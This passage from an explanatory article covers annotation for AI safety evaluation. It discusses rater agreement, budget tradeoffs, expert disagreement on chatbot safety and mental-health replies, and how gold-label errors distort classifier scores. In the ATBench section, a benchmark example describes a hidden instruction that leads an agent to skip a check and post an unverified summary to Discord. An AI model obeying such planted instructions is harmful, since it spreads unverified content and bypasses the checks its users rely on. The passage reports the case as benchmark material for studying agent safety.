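A labeler can also give the same item different answers at different times. Teams measure test-retest consistency by giving a labeler some of the same items again after a delay and comparing the two sets of answers. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) places this kind of consistency in a scheme from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, who distinguished stability over time from agreement between people and from accuracy against a standard.

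A retest helps explain why labelers disagree, which measuring the agreement between them can't do alone. If two labelers disagree but each gives the same answers a month later, they probably read the rule differently. If each of them also changes their own answers, the cause is more likely to be carelessness or ambiguous items.

Few researchers measure test-retest consistency. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which only 56 reported it. One of their interviewees doubted that anyone had ever measured it.

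*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) tested how consistently annotators rated the same items twice, although they rated the similarity of AI responses and not their safety. Annotators used a five-point scale to rate how similar pairs of responses were in form, in meaning and overall. After a substantial delay, they rated some pairs again with the two responses in reverse order. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points, depending on the question.

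Different annotators agreed less well. The correlation between their ratings was 0.69 for form but only 0.45 for meaning. This suggests that individuals had fairly stable but different standards. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an average change in points doesn't correct for chance, so someone who gave almost every pair a 3 would also appear very consistent.

A retest also takes time and money, and the extra work can make reviewers tired and careless. There is no agreed waiting time between the two rounds. After an hour, a reviewer may simply remember the earlier answer, but after six months the reviewer's understanding of the policy may have changed, and a different answer may be an improvement.

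### More items or more raters?

Measuring agreement requires several labels on the same item, and each extra label uses money that could have paid to label a new item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) describe a study of this tradeoff that they ran at Google with two researchers from the Rochester Institute of Technology. With N items and K raters per item, the budget is N × K labels. A budget of 1,000 labels could cover 1,000 items with one label each or 50 items with 20 labels each.

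The researchers wanted to know which split would best show that one model is better than another. They built a simulator, which Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, explain in detail. It works like this:

1. For each imaginary item, the simulator draws a probability for every possible response, such as 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic". It draws these from a distribution fitted to real human ratings.
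2. It uses those probabilities to generate K human responses and K responses from model A. Model A therefore matches the human population exactly.
3. It generates K responses from model B, after mixing some random noise into the probabilities.
4. It scores both models against the human responses, and tests whether A's lead is larger than chance would explain.

Model A is better by design, so a split is efficient if it shows A's lead with few labels. The researchers tried budgets of 100 to 50,000 labels with 1 to 500 raters per item, and repeated the sampling 1,000 times for each combination.

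They fitted the simulator to four collections of ratings. The Toxicity dataset has 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters. DICES has 350 chatbot conversations, which 123 people rated for safety. D3code has 4,554 items, which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness. The fourth collection has 2,000 tweets about jobs, each rated by five people.

The best split depended mostly on how the researchers scored the models. One score was accuracy against the majority vote, which is based on the number of items where the model's most common response matches the most common human response. Another, total variation, compares the full spread of responses. Suppose 60% of people call a comment toxic and a model calls it toxic 90% of the time. The majority answers match, so the item counts as a success for accuracy. The total variation distance is 0.6, the sum of the differences for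 "toxic" (0.3) and "not toxic" (0.3).

The next table gives the smallest budget that was enough to show which model was better on each of the three safety-related datasets when noise made up 30% of model B's probabilities. It also gives the number of raters per item that produced the clearest result at that budget.

| Dataset | Majority-vote accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 120 per item |
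| DICES | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 500 labels, 80 per item |
| D3code | 2,500 labels, 2 per item | 1,000 labels, 140 per item |

When models are compared by accuracy, a fixed number of labels works better with more items and fewer raters per item, because a majority vote discards most of the information extra raters add. With many responses per item, the worse model's majority answer also tends to match the human one, since a little noise seldom overturns a majority, so both models score well and the gap between them shrinks. There are also fewer items, so chance affects the result more. In one set of simulations with 2,500 labels on the Toxicity data, the better model had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with one rater per item, 65% with ten, and 41% with 100.

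Measuring total variation takes more raters because a single label makes opinion look unanimous even when it is divided. Five raters will often split 80 to 20 or 40 to 60 on an item on which the public splits 60 to 40.

Researchers commonly use one to five raters per item. Korn and Welty argue that this is often too few to capture the range of opinion, and that using three or five also leaves less money for covering many items. They recommend more than ten raters when the range of opinion matters. Pandita and colleagues add that the custom of three to five came from research on labels for training models, not for testing them. When the differences between models were small, they found that total variation became less reliable as the number of raters rose from one to ten, and improved only after that.

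Korn and Welty's most quoted figure is that about 1,000 labels can be enough for a reproducible comparison. This held on every dataset for at least one scoring method, but not for every method. When models were scored by accuracy, two of the datasets required 2,500 labels. Comparing models with smaller differences between them also takes more labels.

The most efficient splits can also be impractical. On the Toxicity data, 1,000 labels at 120 per comment would cover only about eight comments. That might be enough in a simulator that draws every item from the same distribution, but it couldn't test a safety policy with dozens of rules and exceptions. The researchers also had no budget to collect new ratings to check their results.

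Another weakness of the simulator is that it treats every label as independent. In practice, one person labels many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected for this by resampling real ratings. In the Toxicity data, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. Accounting for the batches raised the number of labels needed to identify the better model by accuracy from 500 to 2,500. On DICES, where the difference between the models was smaller, the researchers could not identify the better one by accuracy even with 50,000 labels.

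Three raters can be enough for other purposes, such as testing whether a language model can stand in for human annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) found that the results of such a test were stable with three, five, seven or ten annotations per item on six datasets with low human agreement, including DICES. It recommends using at least 100 items.

The accuracy results are more relevant for a gold set tied to a written policy, because the aim is to find the label the policy requires, not to survey opinion. These results support spending most of the budget on additional items. But a team with only one label per item can't calculate kappa and would have no warning if its experts read the policy differently. A sensible compromise is to have two or more experts independently label a random part of the set, and to use the rest of the budget to cover more of the policy. The Google figures can't be used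 to decide how large that part should be, because the raters in those datasets were mostly giving their own opinions. Trained experts may disagree less often, or about different things.

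## Why trained reviewers and experts disagree

When two people label the same item differently, one may have made a mistake, they may have read an unclear rule differently, or they may disagree about what is harmful. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate these causes because each has its own remedy. Better instructions and quality control reduce mistakes, and rewriting a rule can make it clearer. When values differ, someone has to decide whose view the policy will follow, or find a way to accommodate several.

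A common mistake is to judge the wrong text. Many safety datasets contain a user's request and a chatbot's answer but only one label for the pair. If the instructions ask about the answer alone, a labeler who marks a polite refusal as unsafe because the request was vile has judged the request instead.

A ban on "offensive language" causes a different problem, because it is unclear whether a teacher may quote such language in a lesson. Two careful labelers could fully understand the task and still give opposite answers.

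People's values differ more on some subjects than on others. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of eight countries in which people differed widely over how harmful sexually explicit language was, but people in all eight saw support for mass murder as very harmful.

Unclear wording and differing values often overlap as causes of disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a rule that a model should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". A policy team could define each of those words, but every definition would favor some people's understanding over others'. A majority vote hides such problems by turning a two-to-one split into one label, whether the third person was tired, read an exception differently or objected to the rule itself.

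Statistics can help to locate disagreement, though not to explain it. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat each label as a measurement that contains errors:

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Y_ijt is the label that person i gives item j on occasion t, and μ_j is the item's true label. β_j is the error from the item's difficulty, ρ_i is the person's steady tendency, and σ_ijt is a passing lapse, perhaps from tiredness. A reviewer with a large ρ_i is consistently stricter or more lenient than the others. A strict reviewer might have misread the task, taken a vague clause literally or found the content more harmful than colleagues did.

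Another version of the model lets the true label differ from person to person. Chew and colleagues offer a way to test which version fits a task better, and so whether it makes sense to combine people's labels. They tried it on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, not on safety labels.

### Inferring a labeler's rules from their labels

The obvious way to find out why people disagree is to ask them. But explanations take time to write, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Language models' written reasoning has a similar weakness. Oesterling and colleagues therefore try to work out each labeler's rules from the labels alone, using what they call Annotator Policy Models. The method has four steps:

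1. GPT-4o lists the words and phrases that matter for safety in BeaverTails, a public collection of requests and chatbot answers. After merging similar entries, the researchers have 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".
2. Another model marks which concepts are present in each text, about ten on average. The marks record only that a text mentions a weapon, for example, and not whether the mention is harmful.
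3. For each labeler, the researchers fit a small model that predicts "safe" or "unsafe" from the concepts. One version adds up a weight for each concept. The other learns rules of the form "unsafe if A and B are both present, or if C is present".
4. They compare the small models to see which concepts or rules one labeler uses and another doesn't.

The small models treat a text as safe by default, and a concept can only count toward "unsafe". This keeps the rules short and readable, but it means the models can't directly represent exceptions, such as allowing nudity in a medical image. Exceptions often cause disagreement.

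The researchers first tested the method on five language models acting as labelers. The small models' predictions matched the labelers' verdicts 71% to 83% of the time on unseen BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons. The rules were worse at finding unsafe items, catching only 47% of those that one of the labelers, a small Qwen model, had labeled unsafe.

In another test, the researchers had GPT-4o play two labelers with known differences, "Alice", who was told to treat weapons as safe, and "Bob", who was told to treat drugs as safe. The concepts that only Alice's model used were all about drugs, and those that only Bob's used were all about weapons, as they should have been.

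The last test checked whether the concepts influenced the labeler. GPT-4o edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts behind the prediction, and the labeler judged the new versions. The small model and the labeler agreed on most of them. But some edits were poor tests because GPT-4o only added a disclaimer and left the dangerous content in place.

The five language models also disagreed with one another, each pair on between 10% and 20% of the BeaverTails items. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three small Qwen models, all far behind the best models of late 2026. BeaverTails also has no detailed labeling guidelines, so the disagreement mostly reflects how many ways the word "unsafe" can be interpreted. It can't be used to estimate how often models would disagree about a long written policy. Oesterling and colleagues suggest that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people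 relabeled the BeaverTails data, but they extrapolated that range from the models' disagreements.

### What the method found in human labels

The researchers then applied the method to DICES, the collection of chatbot conversations that Google used in its work on the number of raters. In these conversations of up to five turns, people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). For the set of 350 conversations, Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 raters in the US, aiming for equal numbers from 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. Every rater judged the chatbot's final reply in every conversation against 16 safety criteria. Each conversation also has a gold label from trust-and-safety experts, who write rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations.

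Oesterling and colleagues fitted one set of rules to each rater's labels and another to the gold labels, then looked for rules that only the rater used. Some raters marked replies as unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. The researchers classify this as a misunderstanding of the task. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts labeled such replies safe, but the guidelines didn't clearly cover them, so the researchers attribute these disagreements to unclear policy.

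Groups of raters also disagreed with each other about what was unsafe. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot later talked kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, a reply about drinking tea for a cough could be taken as medical advice. College-educated raters objected to it, but raters with less education did not.

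Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what labelers disagree about but not why, so a person still has to decide what caused each pattern. Someone who flags a mild reply to a racist remark may have misunderstood which part of the conversation to judge, or may believe that a mild reply to racism is itself harmful. Either reason would produce the same labels and therefore the same rules. Oesterling and colleagues also report using the labels of all 123 raters, including 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same answer. Some of the patterns may therefore come from people who weren't paying attention.

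The method could help a policy team choose which reviewers to interview. If a rule appears in the labels of 30 reviewers but not in the gold labels, the team could show a few of those reviewers the relevant items and ask what they thought the task was.

### Over 100 raters against the experts

*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compared the raters with the experts on the same 350 conversations. It used the majority view of the 104 raters who remained after 19 were excluded.

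| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of raters: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Majority of raters: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The trained reviewers and the experts disagreed on 34% of the conversations (119). In nearly all of these, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the majority of reviewers passed it. The majority passed 60% of the conversations that the experts called unsafe, but when it did call one unsafe, the experts usually agreed. Agreement between the two groups was only 0.20 on a measure similar to kappa.

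The experts cited bias more often than the raters did. They cited bias about inherited attributes, such as race, in 24.6% of cases, compared with 11.6% for the raters, and bias about gender or sexuality in 11.5%, compared with 2.8%. In one conversation, a user asked why Asian people were "so scrawny", and the chatbot said it might not be the best one to ask and asked why the user wanted to know. The experts labeled the reply unsafe because of bias, but 70 of the 104 raters thought it was safe.

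The raters cited harmful advice more often than the experts did, and also "bot derogation", the dataset's term for a chatbot accepting a user's abuse of it. The two groups agreed least on questions about the institution's own policies. They reported violations of these policies about equally often, but tended to choose different conversations. In one conversation that the experts labelled unsafe, a user celebrating the Fourth of July talked about setting off fireworks and the chatbot joined in. The experts cited a rule about regulated goods. An ordinary American might not see a problem, since fireworks laws vary from state to state.

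Wang and colleagues argue that such differences reflect different kinds of expertise and shouldn't simply be counted as rater errors. Experts know the institution's policies and the reasons behind them, which the institution may not be able to share with outside workers. Raters know how a remark sounds to people like themselves. They cite an earlier study of Twitter images in which community members recognized gang-related items that social work students had missed, despite the students' training in the subject.

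One DICES conversation shows why such knowledge can matter. A user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Among the raters, 71% of Black people and 70% of Latino people called the reply unsafe, compared with 59% of Asian people and 44% of white people. The experts also labeled it unsafe, so a vote among white raters alone would have produced a different label. Across all 350 conversations, though, agreement with the experts was similarly low in every demographic group.

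The argument about expertise is stronger for some disagreements than for others. Someone who doesn't know a company's rule on regulated goods can only guess whether the fireworks conversation breaks it. But a policy expert may be less able than a non-expert to judge whether a reply would upset Black users.

The comparison can't show how much the experts disagreed among themselves. One expert set each gold label and five others then checked it, according to a shorter version of the study, *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2024). The five were therefore not labeling independently, and the dataset has only the final label.

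### When the experts label independently

Mental health is a hard subject for experts to agree on. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. The responses came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model wrote each one. They first spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales, practicing on other examples and discussing their differences. Each then worked alone, scoring every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

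The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales, and values below 0.40 are poor by a common guideline. With all the scales pooled, about 27% of the variation came from the responses, and the rest from differences between the psychiatrists and from errors.

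These figures are low partly because of the material. Like kappa, the intraclass correlation falls when the items are much alike, and four capable chatbots may have produced many responses of similar quality. But this can't explain the largest disagreement, which was over "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", or how clearly a response set out the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this scale, while Expert A mostly gave scores from 3 to 5. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A gave a 4.

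Interviews with the psychiatrists showed why their scores differed. Expert C gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. C thought this was essential because the chatbot can't know how isolated users are or what help they can get. Expert A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The psychiatrists also had different priorities. A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, while Expert B worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and never try again. C put the most weight on the user's culture.

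Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle and that better measurement wouldn't resolve this. The interviews support that conclusion, but the disagreement about boundaries could also come from an unclear rule. The scale didn't specify whether a response must state that it comes from an AI. One added sentence could settle that, and Experts A and C could then apply the same rule even if one of them thought it was a bad one. Expert B's concern is harder to write down because no short rule defines an answer that keeps a distressed person talking.

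The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, with an average deviation of about 0.60 points for each, compared with 0.46 for responses about ADHD. The difference is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale. The study had only three raters, all trained in the US, and each rated every response once, so it couldn't measure how often they would contradict themselves.

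Agreement can also be low in psychiatric diagnosis. Jafari and colleagues note that when psychiatrists tested the current American manual of mental disorders on patients, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Those psychiatrists could talk to the patient, whereas someone rating a chatbot's reply has only a few lines of text and has to imagine its reader.

OpenAI found more agreement on a simpler question, whether a response was desirable. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses involving serious mental health situations. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability.

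These are raw percentages, so how far they exceed chance agreement depends on how many responses the clinicians found desirable, which OpenAI doesn't report. If each clinician found half of them desirable, kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. If each found 80% desirable, it would be only 0.09 to 0.28. The figures therefore don't show that OpenAI's clinicians agreed much better than the three psychiatrists did.

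### When the categories are too close together

Experts can disagree for reasons that have little to do with values. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a test made up of 1,000 records of AI agents at work, including the user's requests, the agent's use of software tools and the results. Each record is labelled according to whether the agent acted safely. Unsafe records have three more labels, for where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted.

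Three graduate students who do research on agent safety independently labeled 50 of the unsafe records. They agreed with the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time on the source of the risk, 84.7% on the harm, and 67.3% on how the agent failed.

That question has 14 possible answers, some of which overlap, compared with eight for the source and ten for the harm. In one of the benchmark's examples, a hidden instruction leads an agent to skip a check and post an unverified summary to the chat service Discord. The list has separate categories for failing to validate a tool's output, leaving out a required step and spreading unverified information, and the agent did all three. Under the guidelines, labelers must choose the one category most central to the chain of events, so two people could agree about everything the agent did and still choose different labels.

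A full check of the benchmark found the same pattern. Five reviewers examined all 1,000 records and changed only five of the safe-or-unsafe labels. They changed 165 detailed labels across 129 of the records that were still labeled unsafe. The reviewers could see the existing labels, which may have led them to make fewer corrections.

Merging categories or letting labelers choose more than one might reduce disagreement about how an agent failed. Li and colleagues allow only one choice because it makes results easier to analyze. The disagreement may not matter if a classifier only has to block unsafe actions, but it would matter to a developer who uses the labels to decide what to fix.

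### Should a gold set keep one label or all the votes?

Researchers disagree about whether a gold set should record one right answer for each item or the full range of opinion. Röttger and colleagues call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. Prescriptive projects have labelers apply a written standard whether or not they agree with it, while descriptive projects have them give their own views, as in a survey.

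Röttger and colleagues showed how much the instructions matter by randomly splitting 60 people into three groups of 20 and having them all label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

A short definition did not improve agreement, probably because people filled the gaps in it with their own opinions. Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, because people could look up answers that the others had to work out for themselves. Since people were assigned to the groups at random, those with detailed guidelines are unlikely to have had more similar values than the rest.

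There is a good case for the prescriptive approach, in which all labelers apply the same written standard. A platform has to leave a post up or take it down, and two users who post the same thing can reasonably expect the same result. Users who think a hate speech rule is too strict can also read it and argue for a change, which they couldn't do if decisions rested on the combined instincts of 20 anonymous labelers. On this view, when labelers disagree, the organization should decide which label is correct and fix the cause of the disagreement.

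*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that labelers also record which guideline they applied to each item, which would help an adjudicator trace a disagreement to a particular guideline.

Adjudication has limits. Röttger and colleagues concede that no guidelines cover every case and that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Choosing one standard also risks ignoring the views of people who had no part in writing it.

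Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication could have settled their psychiatrists' disagreements. The three had already trained together, and longer discussion might only have made them conform. Adjudication also assumes that there is a correct answer, and as Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Averaging the scores is no better. If Expert A gives a response 4 for boundaries and Expert C gives it 2, a model trained on the average of 3 would learn a standard that neither psychiatrist holds.

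Supporters of keeping the votes also point out that a single label hides how divided the raters were. *STABLEVAL* (2026) cites large-scale research in which labels that preserved this split gave better estimates of uncertainty than majority labels. Keeping the votes can also protect minorities, whose objections a model trained only on the majority's labels would never learn. When Oesterling and colleagues compared the rules of each demographic group in DICES with those of the overall majority, most groups had rules that picked out replies they considered unsafe but the majority considered safe.

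Descriptive labels are expensive, however, because it takes many people to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected opinions from 641 people but could cover only 15 texts. Sincere minority views are also hard to tell from careless answers, because a descriptive project has no right answers to check against. Aroyo and colleagues strongly favor preserving disagreement, but they still discarded the answers of 19 raters.

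Much of the dispute comes from using labels for different purposes. A classifier that enforces a written policy needs one label per item, and so does a test of whether reviewers know the policy. The opinions of 104 members of the public can't establish what a company's rule on regulated goods requires. They are much more useful when the company wants to know whether people would find a proposed rule sensible, or how users will react to a chatbot's replies.

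The hardest cases are those the policy doesn't settle, where qualified people disagree for good reasons. If the organization still needs a single label, a policy expert has to choose it. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their general approach before they start, so that readers can interpret each score in light of it. A crisis line could then give more weight to the experts whose approach suits its callers. The operator of a general chatbot can't do this as easily, because they don't know whether the next user is curious or in danger.

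They also suggest treating strong disagreement as a reason for caution, for example by sending similar conversations to a person. This works only if the organization stores every vote, because it can't reconstruct the votes from a majority label. It can still calculate the majority label from the stored votes whenever it needs one.

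## How errors in gold labels distort a classifier's score

A classifier's score measures how often its outputs match the gold labels. When some of those labels are wrong, the score can be too low or too high, depending on whether the classifier makes the same mistakes as the labelers.

### Independent errors lower the score

Suppose a classifier gives yes-or-no verdicts and is wrong on a share m of the items, while the gold labels are wrong on a share e. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so the classifier is no more likely to be wrong on a mislabeled item than on any other. The classifier and the label agree when both are right, which happens on (1 − e)(1 − m) of the items. They also agree when both are wrong, because there are only two possible answers. This happens on em of the items, so

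measured accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − m) + em

If the gold labels are wrong on 10% of items and the classifier is wrong on 5%, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%, although its true accuracy is 95%. A perfect classifier would score only 90%.

Independent errors also bring models' scores closer together. A classifier with a true error rate of 10% would score 82% on the same set, so a real gap of five points shrinks to four. In general, the measured gap is the real gap multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate of the gold labels. The better model still scores higher if the test set is large enough.

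A developer who knows e can work backward to the true error rate:

m = (1 − e − measured accuracy) / (1 − 2e)

With a score of 86% and an e of 10%, this gives an error rate of 5%. But the result depends heavily on e, which developers seldom know exactly. If e were 8%, the same score would give 7.1%, and if e were 12%, 2.6%.

### Shared errors raise the score

The formula changes if the classifier tends to be wrong on the same items as the gold labels. Let s be the share of items on which both are wrong. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on e + m − 2s of the items, so

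measured accuracy = 1 − e − m + 2s

The table compares three classifiers on 1,000 items, of which 100 have wrong gold labels.

| Classifier | Its errors | Errors it shares with the gold labels | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong on 5%, independent errors | 50 | 5 | 95% | 86% |
| Wrong on 10%, mostly shared errors | 100 | 80 | 90% | 96% |

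The least accurate classifier gets the highest score, above even the perfect classifier. It repeats the labelers' mistakes on 80 items and is marked correct on them, while the perfect classifier's right answers to those items are marked wrong. A score overstates a classifier's accuracy whenever the classifier repeats more than half of the gold set's errors.

Foody (2023) simulated both situations in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, using a classifier that was 80% accurate and reference labels that were 90% accurate. The classifier appeared to be 74% accurate when the errors were independent, as the formula predicts. When the classifier was also wrong on every mislabeled item, it appeared to be 90% accurate.

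Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new test with an imperfect older one. Obradović (2022) reexamined a widely used rapid test for COVID-19 in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*. The final results of the study behind the test's emergency authorization implied that it missed 15.4% of infections. But that study assumed laboratory PCR results were always correct, and PCR also misses some infections. Suppose PCR finds 90 of every 100 infected people. The rapid test would miss about 14 of those 90. If it also missed the ten people PCR missed, its true miss rate would be about 24%. Obradović calculated that the true rate was between 20% and 23.9%, assuming that PCR catches 90% of infections and gives no false positives.

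A similar calculation gives the range of a safety classifier's true error rate when nobody knows how many errors it shares with the gold labels. If 10% of all the gold labels are wrong and the classifier agrees with 96% of all the gold labels, it must agree with wrong labels on at least 6% of the items. Its true error rate is therefore between 6% and 14%. For a classifier that agrees with 86% of the same labels, the range is 4% to 24%.

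### Why classifiers repeat labelers' mistakes

A classifier is likely to share the gold set's errors when the same reviewers labeled its training data. If they wrongly think an adult content policy bans medical images, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to flag medical images. Those flags will then be scored as correct against the gold set. Splitting the labeled items at random into a training set and a test set doesn't help, because the misreading is in both sets.

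Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found this effect in ordinary datasets. They used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio, then had five crowd workers check each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest sets. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets. On the mislabeled items, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often, because they had learned the labelers' habits better.

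These errors were too few to change the overall ranking of the models. But on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the small model ResNet-18 would have scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels if the prevalence of mislabeled examples had risen by 6%.

Using a language model to set the gold labels creates another source of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. When one model's answers served as the answer key, weaker models scored too high and stronger ones too low. With yes-or-no safety labels, two models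 that are both wrong about an item always give it the same wrong label.

More recent models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. On a general test they were 91% to 93% accurate, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their average accuracy was 71% and their errors were about as strongly correlated as on the general test. Some of these joint errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, since one wrong label makes three correct models look wrong.

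The same doubt arises when developers use models to check a gold set. For *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), which combines seven safety benchmarks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabeled 150 items without seeing the existing labels. The models agreed more with each other (kappa 0.92) than with those labels (0.89 and 0.87, respectively). Either a few labels are wrong or the two models share a few mistakes, and kappa can't show which.

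*GLiGuard* (2026) inspected some of its safety classifier's apparent errors on five benchmarks and concluded that a substantial share came from ambiguous or arguably incorrect gold labels. This may be right, though the developers were judging their own model. But an inspection like this covers only items where the classifier and the label disagree, so it cannot find items where both make the same mistake.

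### When violations are rare

A small rate of labeling errors can distort a classifier's score much more when violations are rare. Suppose a gold set has 10,000 items, of which 100 are violations. The labelers catch 90% of the violations and wrongly flag 1% of the other 9,900 items. Their labels are 98.9% accurate. The table shows how a perfect classifier would score against these labels.

| | Gold label: violation | Gold label: acceptable | Total |
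|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Classifier does not flag | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The classifier's measured precision is 90%, because the labelers missed ten of the 100 violations it flagged. Its measured recall is about 48% (90 out of 189), because the gold set also contains 99 false violations, which all count as misses.

A classifier that copied all the labelers' mistakes would score 100% on both measures. Its true precision would be 48%, so more than half its flags would be wrong.

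The same labelers would distort the scores much less on a balanced set. With 5,000 violations and 5,000 acceptable items, they would catch 4,500 violations and wrongly flag 50 acceptable items. A perfect classifier's measured recall would then be 98.9%, though its measured precision would still be 90%.

Foody found similar distortions at a prevalence of 10%, with reference labels that were 90% accurate. The classifier's true recall was 80%, but it appeared to be 50% when the classifier's errors were independent of the errors in the labels. When the classifier and the labels shared errors, the classifier's precision appeared to be 65%, but it was really 31%.

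Label errors also distort estimates of prevalence. In the example with 10,000 items, the labels imply a prevalence of 1.89%, almost twice the true figure. In Foody's simulations, labels with an 18% error rate made a true prevalence of 1% look more than 18 times as high.

### How much a small gold set can tell

Even perfect labels leave uncertainty if there are few of them, because a different sample of items would have given a different score. For a score p on n randomly chosen items, the usual 95% margin of error is about

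1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A classifier that scores 90% on 400 items has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. A developer would need four times as many items to halve that margin.

For recall, n is the number of violations, not the size of the whole set. If a gold set contains 20 violations and the classifier catches 16, its recall is 80% with a margin of about 17.5 points. The simple formula is rough with so few items, and the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives a range of 58% to 92%. The random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts contained only 27 violations, so Gemini's recall of 67% on it had a margin of about 18 points.

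A small set can still reveal large differences between models. Hu used about 200 items from each of the seven benchmarks, half harmful and half benign, and found that the ranking of the models was stable with about 100 from each. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the benign items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of the harmful ones.

Developers can detect smaller differences between two classifiers if they test both on the same items and compare the results item by item. Suppose two classifiers score 90% and 93% on the same 400 items. If they disagree on 28 items and the higher scorer is right on 20 of those, the margin of error on the three-point gap is about 2.6 points. If they disagree on 100 items and the higher scorer is right on 56, the margin is about 4.9 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

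Adding more labels for the same items helps less than it seems to. Hossain and colleagues tested whether one system's responses were better than another's by having five small language models, each run with two prompts, vote on pairs of responses. A set of 100 pairs therefore produced 1,000 votes. The difference between the systems was statistically significant in 79% of resampled sets when the researchers treated every vote as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

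Obradović notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires studies of diagnostic tests to report such margins. They cover only sampling error. If 10% of the gold labels are wrong, a perfect classifier tested on a million items will score about 90%, with a tiny margin of error that excludes its true accuracy of 100%.

### Matching several policies at once

The scoring rule can also make a classifier look much worse than its individual decisions are. In OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-safeguard, a model had to match the gold labels for several policies at once. The best model, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2%, GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2%, and the gpt-oss models that had not been trained for this task scored about 32%.

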